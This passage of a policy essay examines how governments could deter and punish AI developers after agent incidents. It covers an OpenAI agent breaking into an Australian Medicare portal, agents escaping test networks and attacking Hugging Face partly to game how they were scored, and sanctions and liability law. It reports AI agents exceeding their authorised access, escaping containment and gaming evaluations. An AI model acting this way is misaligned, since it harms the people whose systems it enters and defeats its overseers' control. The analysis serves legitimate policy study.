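Inspection is the harder problem for an outsider. An engineer can open a route in the morning and close it at night, and the only trace may be on the company's own servers. Even the company's own government often lacks the right to look. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in the UK's AI rules, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, independent checks of companies' safety claims, and controls on training and internal use.

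### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody told the government for almost three months. The agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had been asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

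The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, dates the break-in to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

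The agent had found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a means of regaining access.

OpenAI did not notice at the time. It found the episode while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed the address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the national cyber security centre that day. The prime minister's office learned of the flaw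 nine days after the email arrived. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the break-in. The company took up to 54 days to find and document what its agent had done, and better monitoring might have shortened that time. For the other 29 days, it knew but had not told Australia. A threat of punishment could have shortened that delay without any new technology, because OpenAI's staff could already have sent the email.

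No law required OpenAI to send the email. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notifying victims was at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The tabled timeline doesn't show Services Australia noticing anything before the email, so OpenAI could probably have kept quiet. A heavy penalty for the break-in, with no reduction for reporting it, would have given the company a reason to keep quiet.

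### Australia's response

On 10 November Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that his government had ordered after the breach. He also announced a regulator for AI safety, with legislation to follow in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the planned duties, which amount to practice-based rules. Frontier developers would have to

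- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent evaluators test their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety frameworks
- adapt when the government updates its standards

The regulator could impose "significant penalties" for breaches. Nobody has yet settled how large the penalties will be, which companies the rules will cover or what counts as "rapidly". The review only asks officials to consider a deadline for reports, so Australia has announced a direction but has not yet changed its law.

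The review also asked officials to study a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it had developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Because the offence requires harm first, it is a negligence rule. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if its staff or agents bribe a foreign official on its behalf, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures against bribery. The company, which holds the records, must therefore show that it took care. This would suit AI cases well, but Australia has not yet drafted an AI version.

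Existing criminal law is poorly suited to punishing unsafe AI development because hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew and intended. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law.

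Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor. Punishing OpenAI to deter others would also have meant punishing the company that told him about it.

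Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, but the government has not said how much. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises a more detailed proposal from a parliamentary committee's final report. Under the proposal, regulators could not base a penalty on information that a company had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and punish what they found.

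The Medicare case would test that distinction, because the government learned of the break-in from the offender. The government's server records might prove the intrusion independently, but investigators would know where to look only because of the report. A company that reports first is close to immune if the law forbids investigators to follow that lead, but has little protection if the law allows it. Denmark received far more reports after giving air traffic controllers immunity, but the immunity protected individuals, not a company with profits to lose.

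### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under existing laws that apply to any business. He alleges that the attack on Hugging Face in July was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them without proper oversight in an environment with exploitable flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

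IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, a comparison close to Learned Hand's in the sunken barge case.

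These claims apply to unintended crossings mainly through foreseeability. The state doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack if it can show that a sensible developer would have foreseen something like it. The escapes in May and June are strong evidence that agents would try to escape again, but weaker evidence that they would attack Hugging Face, which they did partly because they guessed wrong about how OpenAI scored them. Courts usually ask whether a party could foresee the general kind of harm, so the earlier escapes may be enough.

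According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. He is right that the problem is common, as the incidents at Anthropic and AISI show.

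American courts don't always accept common practice as a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost another company's barges in a storm. Working radios would have warned the crews, but few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new precaution, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A Californian court need not follow this federal ruling, but it could reason the same way about sealed test networks.

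The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It names two OpenAI entities, and has left room to add up to 100 others. The total depends on what counts as a violation:

| If a violation is | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action by the agents in the Hugging Face break-in | about 17,600 | $88 million |
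| Each of a million people whom OpenAI misled | 1 million | $5 billion |

The last row is hypothetical, but Californian courts have counted violations in a similar way. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI may therefore face more risk from the claim about its public statements than from the claim about its agents' actions. A developer could reduce that risk by saying less about safety, without making any test safer.

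California also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to seal test networks would impose a practice-based rule on one company through a lawsuit about a past crossing. The order could also cost OpenAI far more than the penalties if it delayed a new model.

No court has ruled on either claim. Separately, a group of 15 states has demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

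The figure of 80 losses of control that Bonta cited when he announced the suit came from OpenAI. Other developers may conclude that being candid with investigators will hurt them. The Australian committee's proposal is meant to reduce this problem.

### What AI safety laws punish

Several governments have written rules specifically for the most capable models. All of these rules penalize developers for failing to follow required practices, and none sets a penalty for a crossing itself.

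| Law | What a developer can be punished for | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (fines possible since August 2026) | Intentionally or negligently failing to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents, or give regulators information or access | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
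| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Failing to publish a safety framework or to follow it, failing to report a critical safety incident, or misleading the public about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | Similar failures, with a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

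The American laws mostly hold a developer to its own promises. Under California's SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. This avoids the dispute over standards but rewards vague frameworks. A developer that promises never to test attack agents with a live internet connection can be fined for running such a test, while one that promises "appropriate isolation" can argue that the same test complied. New York's legislature first passed a bill that banned releasing a model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and follows California's approach.

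The port case might fall outside much of this legislation. SB 53 requires a report of a loss of control mainly when it causes death or injury, and nobody in the port was hurt. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, but the cranes were working again within a week. The AI Act also exempts research and testing of a model before it goes on the market. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the Commission might be unable to fine a company for a similar attack on a European firm. In 2026, outsiders were often in the most danger during this testing period, when developers ran models with their safeguards switched off.

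### Whether the fines are large enough

Only the EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, comes near the $2.5 billion threshold from the worked example. It reaches that threshold only for developers with annual revenue of more than $83 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025 and could face a fine of over $12 billion. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million.

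But the $2.5 billion threshold applies to penalties imposed only after a crossing. Under a practice-based rule, a maximum fine of $600 million is enough to offset the $100 million cost of care if the Commission has at least a one-in-six chance of catching a careless developer in a given year and imposes the full amount. That is a demanding requirement, but a foreign government would need much higher odds.

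The American penalties are too small by this measure. If the state caught half of all violations, a developer would have to commit 200 a year under SB 53, or about 67 under New York's higher rate, before taking care cost less than the expected penalties. The penalties are also smaller than the $5 million per case that would deter a company with 80 minor crossings a year. California's request for $2,500 from each of two defendants totals $5,000, a thousandth of that amount, if each incident counts as one violation.

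These comparisons use an invented cost of $100 million, but some precautions cost far less. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident within three days costs a large developer very little, so a fine of $1 million may well be enough to ensure both, though it won't persuade a developer to delay a major model for a week.

Current laws affect small firms the least. SB 53's penalties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, and New York's final law uses a similar threshold. A start-up worth $1 billion but with little revenue would face a maximum EU fine of €15 million, which is less than it would cost the firm to take care. In the model, a $200 million penalty would change the start-up's decision. It could pay that much, but no current statute would impose a penalty that large on it.

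Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Losing the European market would cost a large developer far more than 3% of its revenue. The threat works best for released models, because a company testing an unreleased one has nothing to withdraw yet.

### Practices that another state could check

Country B cannot enforce Country A's statutes. The two could agree on an international line against certain practices, but only if B could tell when a company in A had crossed it.

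| Practice a line could forbid | How another state could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing attack agents on a network with a route to the internet | Evaluators inside the company, or records of the network's connections | A route can open and close between visits |
| Running such tests without monitoring that stops them automatically | An inspector triggers a harmless alarm and times the response | The company may prepare for the drill |
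| Keeping no tamper-evident logs | An outside body receives a code for each log as the company writes it | A matching code doesn't show that the log is complete |
| Notifying a victim late | The victim compares the dates | The victim must know who was responsible |
| Publishing no safety framework | Anyone can look | The document may not describe what engineers do |

The duty to notify is the easiest for a victim to check, because the victim knows when it was told. It is harder to decide when the time limit should start. If a company had 72 hours from discovering the crossing, OpenAI's time would have run out by 15 August, almost four weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But Australia would have needed internal records to learn the date of discovery, and a company that never reviewed its logs would never face a deadline. If a daily charge ran from the crossing itself, companies would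 also be penalized for careless monitoring. At $1 million a day, the charge would have reached $54 million on 12 August. However, a company that discovered an old crossing would then owe a large sum as soon as it reported it, and might choose not to.

Sealed networks would prevent more harm than prompt notices, but someone has to be inside the company to check them. The Australian committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. It suggests laboratories training models abroad could meet the requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes. In the port case, A's own institute would place people in the company and share their findings with B. A would not have to admit B's officials, who might be spies, but B would have to trust an institute that A's ministers fund. Evaluators from a third country would be a compromise if both governments accepted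 them.

States have only begun to discuss such standards. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). His proposed safeguards include human control, incident reports and independent assessment of how companies manage risk. AISI is to publish draft technical standards for discussion. If those standards named the practices a developer must avoid, governments could hold companies to something more precise than "reasonable steps".

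A line on sealed networks would bind governments as well as companies. Britain would have been among the first to cross it, in AISI's July exercise.

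## Punishing foreign AI companies and their executives directly

Country B could bypass A's government and punish the company directly. It could freeze the company's money, bar its executives from the country, cut off its supply of computer chips, close B's market to it, or charge someone with a crime. These threats would target the people who chose how much care to take. But B would be acting from outside A, so it could take away only what the company or its executives own, buy or sell within B's reach.

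### What each tool needs

| Tool | Who can use it to much effect | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze and travel ban | A state whose banks or visas the target needs | Little at first, but the target's government may retaliate |
| Export blacklist | A state whose companies supply something hard to replace | Its exporters lose customers |
| Exclusion from a market | A state with many of the target's customers | Its own people and firms lose the product |
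| Indictment and extradition | A state whose law covers the act and that can get the suspect arrested | Prosecutors must show their evidence, and another government may detain foreigners in return |

Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year and earns 1% of it in B. Closing B's market costs the developer at most $200 million a year, so B would have to keep it closed for more than 12 years to inflict the $2.5 billion penalty from the worked example. If the developer earned 20% of its revenue in B, B could inflict that penalty in under eight months.

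The United States has the strongest version of most of these tools, because banks settle most dollar payments through New York and American export rules reach most advanced AI chips. But most of the leading developers are based there, and the Entity List, its export blacklist, covers only foreign companies (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*). No other state could do as much to an American developer as the United States could do to a Chinese one.

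Even the United States worries about the consequences of punishing foreign companies. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of government departments had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Officials had not updated the list since October, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*.

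### What spyware companies did after sanctions

The best record of direct punishment involves the makers of spyware, software that secretly takes over phones. These private companies sell dangerous software, and their home governments have often tolerated them.

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department blacklisted the Israeli company NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) said that NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru, had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. Anyone exporting American goods to either company now needs a licence, and under the department's rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), officials refuse applications by default.

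The blacklisting hurt NSO, judging by the company's efforts to escape it. Panagiotopoulos counts at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024. American investors have since bought into the company, its chief executive has left, and its new chairman is David Friedman, a former ambassador to Israel and a friend of Donald Trump. American ownership might make the blacklisting redundant. There is less evidence that the blacklisting reduced the harm done by the company's product, Pegasus. In September 2023, almost two years after the blacklisting, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found a Pegasus attack on the iPhone of someone working for a Washington-based civil society group.

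NSO has always maintained that only its customers operate Pegasus. On 2 December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that the company "had full access" to what Poland's previous government collected with Pegasus (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). That week Polish prosecutors charged nine people over the use of Pegasus. The company in the port case could not blame a customer, because it ran the agent itself.

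The United States went further against Intellexa, the group behind a rival product called Predator. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned five of its companies, its founder Tal Dilian and another leader, Sara Hamou, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. The Treasury added more names in September. CyberScoop reported that the number of servers delivering Predator fell from a peak of around 80 to almost none. But Amnesty International had seen the decline begin around October 2023, when journalists published an investigation of the company, about five months before any sanctions.

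Sanctions probably added to the damage. A Google researcher quoted by SC Media thought Intellexa had lost some customers and some suppliers of software flaws because of them. In June 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) reported a resurgence in Intellexa's activity, though it remained below its earlier level. New domain names may have hidden some of its activity, according to The Record's *Researchers find Predator spyware is being used in several countries, including Iraq* (2025), and Vögele (2025) found Intellexa still operating in several countries with changed servers and techniques. The measured decline may therefore be partly a real drop in activity and partly concealment.

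In December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou and two others. Newsmax's *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025) quotes an unnamed official as saying they had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa. Schelling's promise requires that a sanction end when the target complies. But the Treasury's notice gave no reasons, and a Citizen Lab researcher quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives* asked whether the three had really stopped. Other executives therefore can't learn from the case what they would have to do to get their own sanctions lifted.

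### How often targeted sanctions work

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), an international group of scholars and practitioners, has scored the sanctions that the UN Security Council aims at particular people, organisations or goods. It scores each episode from 1 to 5 for the outcome and from 0 to 5 for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode is a success if the outcome scores at least 4 and the contribution at least 3, which means that sanctions reinforced other measures. The criteria for an outcome score of 4 depend on the purpose of the sanctions. *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* (Biersteker and van Bergeijk) reports the success rates.

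| Purpose | Lowest outcome that counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce a change in behaviour | The target meets most of the UN's objectives | 10% |
| Constrain what the target can do | The target's costs rise and it makes minor changes of strategy | 27% |
| Signal that the target broke a norm | The UN states the norm and the target is strongly stigmatised | 27% |

The 10% figure is a poor guide to whether B could change how a company tests its agents. The sample has 63 episodes, 59% of which concern armed conflict (Eckert, 2016, *Statement for the Record*), and getting a rebel army to lay down its weapons is much harder than getting a company to close a route to the internet. Diplomats were also negotiating in more than 95% of the episodes, and some outside force was in use in about half, so how much the sanctions contributed is a matter of judgement.

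The sample also leaves out successful threats, because if a government backs down when threatened with sanctions, there are no sanctions to score. Biersteker and van Bergeijk think threats work better than sanctions, which is encouraging for deterrence.

But they found that sanctions hurt most when the target doesn't expect them, since a target with warning can find other suppliers and customers. Deterrence requires that warning. A developer that takes B's announcement seriously might close its test network, or it might move its money out of B's banks, which is cheaper. They also found that about 40% of the sanctions that changed behaviour did so in the first year, so a 12-year closure of B's market would lose much of its force long before it had cost the developer $2.5 billion.

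### Indictments and arrests

In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies. None has stood trial. In September 2015, when the United States was also threatening sanctions, Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye found that successful break-ins by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014, soon after the indictment, though it also credited publicity and changes within the Chinese military. By the end of 2018 American officials were indicting more Chinese hackers and accusing China of breaking the agreement.

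Hackers whom a state protects can usually avoid punishment by staying in that country. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers and two other men over the theft of data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. Only Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada, went to prison in the United States, with a five-year sentence.

Executives of global companies travel more and own more assets that a court can seize. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris. Magistrates charged him with complicity in crimes users committed on Telegram, which he denies, and barred him from leaving France. A month later Telegram announced that it would give the phone numbers and internet addresses of rule-breakers to authorities with valid legal requests. Telegram reported meeting 14 American requests in the first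 nine months of 2024 and about 900 over the whole year.

The Telegram case is the clearest example of a threat to one person changing a foreign company's practice within weeks. But Telegram could comply by deciding to answer the requests it received. An AI executive under the same pressure could order monitoring or sealed networks just as quickly, but would not know whether those measures would work.

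A country that arrests a foreign executive can also face retaliation, even when it acts at another country's request. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Within days China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It held them for more than 1,000 days and released them only when Meng went home under a deal with American prosecutors. If B asked a third country to arrest the head of one of A's leading AI companies, that country would have to expect similar retaliation.

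### Guilt without intent

The officers and hackers in these indictments meant to break in, but nobody at the company in the port case did. A prosecutor would therefore need a law that punishes executives for failing to prevent a violation, as American food law does.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and in March 1972, after a clean-up, they again found contaminated food there. Acme pleaded guilty. Park fought the charges, saying that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". A jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

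The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975), with three of the nine justices dissenting. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to show that he knew of the contamination or wanted it. The majority held that executives have a duty to set up measures to prevent violations. A defendant can still argue that he was "powerless". If he offers some evidence for this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

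The responsible corporate officer doctrine answers part of the objection that executives lack control. The company head in the port case may never have heard of the open route, but she could have insisted that nobody test an attack agent on a network connected to the internet. If the agent had escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, she would have a stronger claim that she was powerless to prevent it. A prosecutor might reply that she could have cancelled the test, and the Park decision doesn't settle whether that would be enough to convict her. Earlier warnings would also count against her. The letter about Philadelphia weakened Park's defence because mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities.

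The doctrine is narrow, however, because courts apply it under statutes for which Congress dropped the usual requirement of intent, mainly food, drug and some environmental laws. American hacking law requires intentional access, so prosecutors could not simply charge an AI executive under that law as they charged Park. Speakers at a panel for congressional staff in October 2026 warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*. Prosecutors rarely use the doctrine, and the penalties are usually light. One of the harshest came in 2015, when a judge sentenced two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, to three months in jail each after a salmonella outbreak. Extradition is unlikely for offences this minor, since most treaties cover only acts that both countries treat as serious crimes.

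### How much an executive would have to lose

Personal punishment could deter the start-up that no fine can, because its founder can lose more than her company. Suppose the start-up is worth $1 billion and she owns 20% of it. Taking care costs the company $100 million a year, and her share of that is $20 million. It also lowers the yearly chance that a penalty wipes out the company from 5% to 1%, which is worth $8 million a year to her. The threat of personal punishment has to make up the remaining $12 million. If taking care also makes that punishment four percentage points less likely each year, the punishment must be as bad for her as losing $300 million. Prison might be that bad, but a ban on visiting B would not.

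If inspectors caught carelessness half the time and could punish an executive for it before any crossing, a punishment as bad for her as losing $24 million would cover the remaining $12 million.

A hired safety manager with no shares loses almost nothing by being careful, so a much smaller threat would persuade him. But he may not have the authority to delay a test, and a manager who risks jail and gains nothing from speed may demand precautions that do little good, like the doctors who ordered extra tests. Companies can reimburse an executive's fine or insure him against it, but nobody can serve a travel ban or jail sentence for him.

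### Florida, Australia and international crimes

The first big attempt to hold the head of an AI company personally liable came on 1 June 2026, when Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026) reports that the state accuses Altman of approving harmful features of ChatGPT and promoting it as safe. Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April over a shooting at Florida State University that the gunman allegedly used ChatGPT to plan.

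The ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for a defective design, and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). One allegation is that OpenAI moved up the release of its GPT-4o model to beat Google and cut months of planned safety testing to about a week. OpenAI points to the protections it has added for minors.

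The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, not agents that break into other people's systems, but Florida alleges the same kind of choice as in the port case, to go ahead instead of waiting. Florida also goes less far than the Park doctrine, because it claims that Altman made the decisions himself, while the prosecution of Park rested on his position. California's later suit over the Hugging Face attack was against OpenAI's companies.

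Australia shows how hard it is for a foreign government to do the same. After an OpenAI agent got into the country's Medicare statistics portal, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Conditions for a prosecution were about as favourable as they could be, since the break-in had happened on an Australian server, OpenAI had admitted it, and the United States is an ally with an extradition treaty. Yet by November the police had not opened an investigation, and the government had turned to new legislation.

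International criminal law offers even less. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and normally requires intent and knowledge. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime comes closer, because it obliges its members to make companies liable when poor supervision allows someone acting under the company's authority to commit a hacking offence for its benefit. But a human being must commit the offence, and must do so intentionally.

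The closest developed model for a new crime is ecocide, which Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed in 2024 to add to the International Criminal Court's list. A panel of lawyers' 2021 draft definition covers unlawful or reckless acts by people who know that severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage is substantially likely. An AI version could reach executives who continued a training run after their staff had warned that they would probably lose control of the system. It would not reach the engineer who left a route open. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the court, and in 2025 the United States sanctioned several of its judges over cases involving Americans and Israelis.

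### Hiding and moving

An executive who faces prison has more reason to hide a crossing than her company does, and she may be the one who decides whether to report it. B could protect people who report and punish those who stay silent, as Denmark did with its air traffic controllers. The protection would have to cover the executive, or she would still gain by keeping quiet.

Companies under threat can also move. Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* describes how spyware makers rename themselves and spread subsidiaries across several countries. In response, the Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's people as well as its companies, because a person can't re-register in another country as a company can.

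A frontier developer is much less mobile than a spyware company because it needs huge data centres and thousands of engineers, but its riskiest tests are easier to move. A contractor in a third country could run them on rented computers, and if an agent escaped, B would find a small firm with few assets and a little-known executive. Holding the developer's own officers responsible for tests of its models anywhere would close this loophole in theory, but B would still need to find out whose model it was.

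## Whether a threatened government can make its own AI companies more careful

Country A's government can send inspectors into its AI companies, shut down a test network the same afternoon and take away a licence. Country B can't do these things, but it can try to make A's ministers do them by threatening A. For this indirect deterrence to work, the threat must lead the ministers to impose and enforce a rule, the rule must make the companies more careful, and that care must make crossings rarer.

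Suppose again that a careless developer has a 10% chance of a crossing each year, and that each of the first three steps succeeds independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the company takes care | Yearly chance of a crossing if care lowers it to 2% | Yearly chance if care lowers it only to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2% | 9% |
| 90% | 73% | 4.2% | 9.3% |
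| 60% | 22% | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| One step is sure to fail | 0% | 10% | 10% |

A heavier threat improves only the first step, getting ministers to act. In the 60% row, a threat that made them certain to act would lower the yearly chance from 8.3% to 7.1%. If A has no inspectors who understand agents, the size of the threat makes no difference.

### Punishing a government that is trying

*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) studies powers that rely on a local ruler to prevent raids, riots or terrorism because the ruler is better placed to do it. The stronger power sees how bad each disturbance is but not how hard the ruler tried to prevent it. It can respond with force, which hurts both sides, and it decides how much to use.

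Even under the best arrangement available to the power, it sometimes intervenes although the ruler is always making an effort. This is because the ruler would stop trying if bad outcomes went unpunished, just as firms in Green and Porter's cartel would stop cooperating.

The model also predicts how long a punishment should last. A power that could commit itself in advance would make its intervention permanent, because that threat gives the ruler the strongest reason to try. Intervening also hurts the power, so one that can't commit itself will intervene only if it expects the ruler to cooperate afterwards. Interventions therefore have to end, and harsher ones have to end sooner. Beyond a certain point, a harsher punishment frightens the ruler less because it will be so short.

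If effort becomes more burdensome for the ruler, the intervening power's interventions become harsher, more frequent and shorter. A race to build powerful AI would have this effect on A's government, because each week's delay would hurt it more. If disturbances become more damaging to the intervening power, its interventions become harsher but not more frequent.

Padró i Miquel and Yared's oldest example is Rome's frontier on the Rhine. In AD 9 Arminius, a Germanic noble with Roman citizenship who was supposed to help keep the peace, destroyed three legions. Rome answered with a brutal campaign from AD 14 to 16, after which the emperor Tiberius recalled his general and went back to holding the tribes responsible for raids from their land. More raids and reprisals followed in AD 21, 42 and 50. They also discuss Israel's dealings with the Palestinian Authority in the 1990s. The Authority arrested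 1,200 suspected Islamists after suicide bombings in 1996, but newspapers reported rumours that it quietly released such prisoners within weeks, and outsiders couldn't tell how hard it was trying. The cases show that the model describes something real, but Padró i Miquel and Yared chose them as illustrations and don't claim that Israel's interventions were the best available.

Country B lacks two advantages that Rome had over the tribes. Rome was far stronger, and its legions could guard the frontier while they punished the tribes. B's sanctions would not supervise A's laboratories.

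B does have one advantage, because a government answers for many companies. Suppose A has ten developers. B will see at least one crossing in 65% of years if all of them are careless, and in 18% if all are careful. If B starts out thinking the two equally likely, it will put the chance that they are careless at 78% after a year with a crossing and 30% after a year without one. B learned almost nothing from a single company's quiet year. But even a government doing everything right would have a crossing about once every five years, and B would have to punish at least some of those crossings.

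### Governments that cannot comply

*Triadic Deterrence* (2012), by the political scientists Boaz Atzili and Wendy Pearlman, examines Israel's attempts to make neighbouring states restrain armed groups. Their later book covers 70 years of these conflicts. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern author illuminates an evolving feature of the international security landscape*, they argue that such coercion can succeed only against a strong regime, because a state needs political cohesion and capable institutions to act against an armed group.

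Syria and Lebanon show how a government's strength can affect its response to punishment. Unstable Syrian governments let Palestinian guerrillas operate in the 1960s despite Israeli reprisals. Hafez al-Assad, who took power in 1970 and built a much firmer regime, kept the Golan Heights quiet for decades after 1974, although he backed groups that attacked Israel from Lebanon. In December 1968 Israeli commandos destroyed about a dozen airliners at Beirut airport to make Lebanon's weak government act against Palestinian fighters. The prime minister resigned within weeks, and in November 1969 Lebanon signed an agreement that let the fighters operate from its territory.

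A government that does comply may only move the problem elsewhere. King Hussein of Jordan drove out the Palestinian armed groups in 1970 and 1971, mainly because they threatened his rule, and they regrouped in Lebanon. Sudan made Osama bin Laden leave in May 1996 under pressure from the United States, Saudi Arabia and others, and he planned the September 2001 attacks from Afghanistan.

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, whose governments are strong in Atzili and Pearlman's sense and could restrain a company if they chose to, but hardly any state can threaten them. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) compares Israel's failure to make Lebanon rein in Hezbollah in the 1990s with two successes. In 1938 Nazi Germany got Britain and France to coerce Czechoslovakia, and in 1973 the Soviet Union got the United States to coerce Israel.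 In both successes, the state making the threat was a great power that could plausibly start a major war. Country B, with its port, is not such a power.

### Russia and the REvil gang

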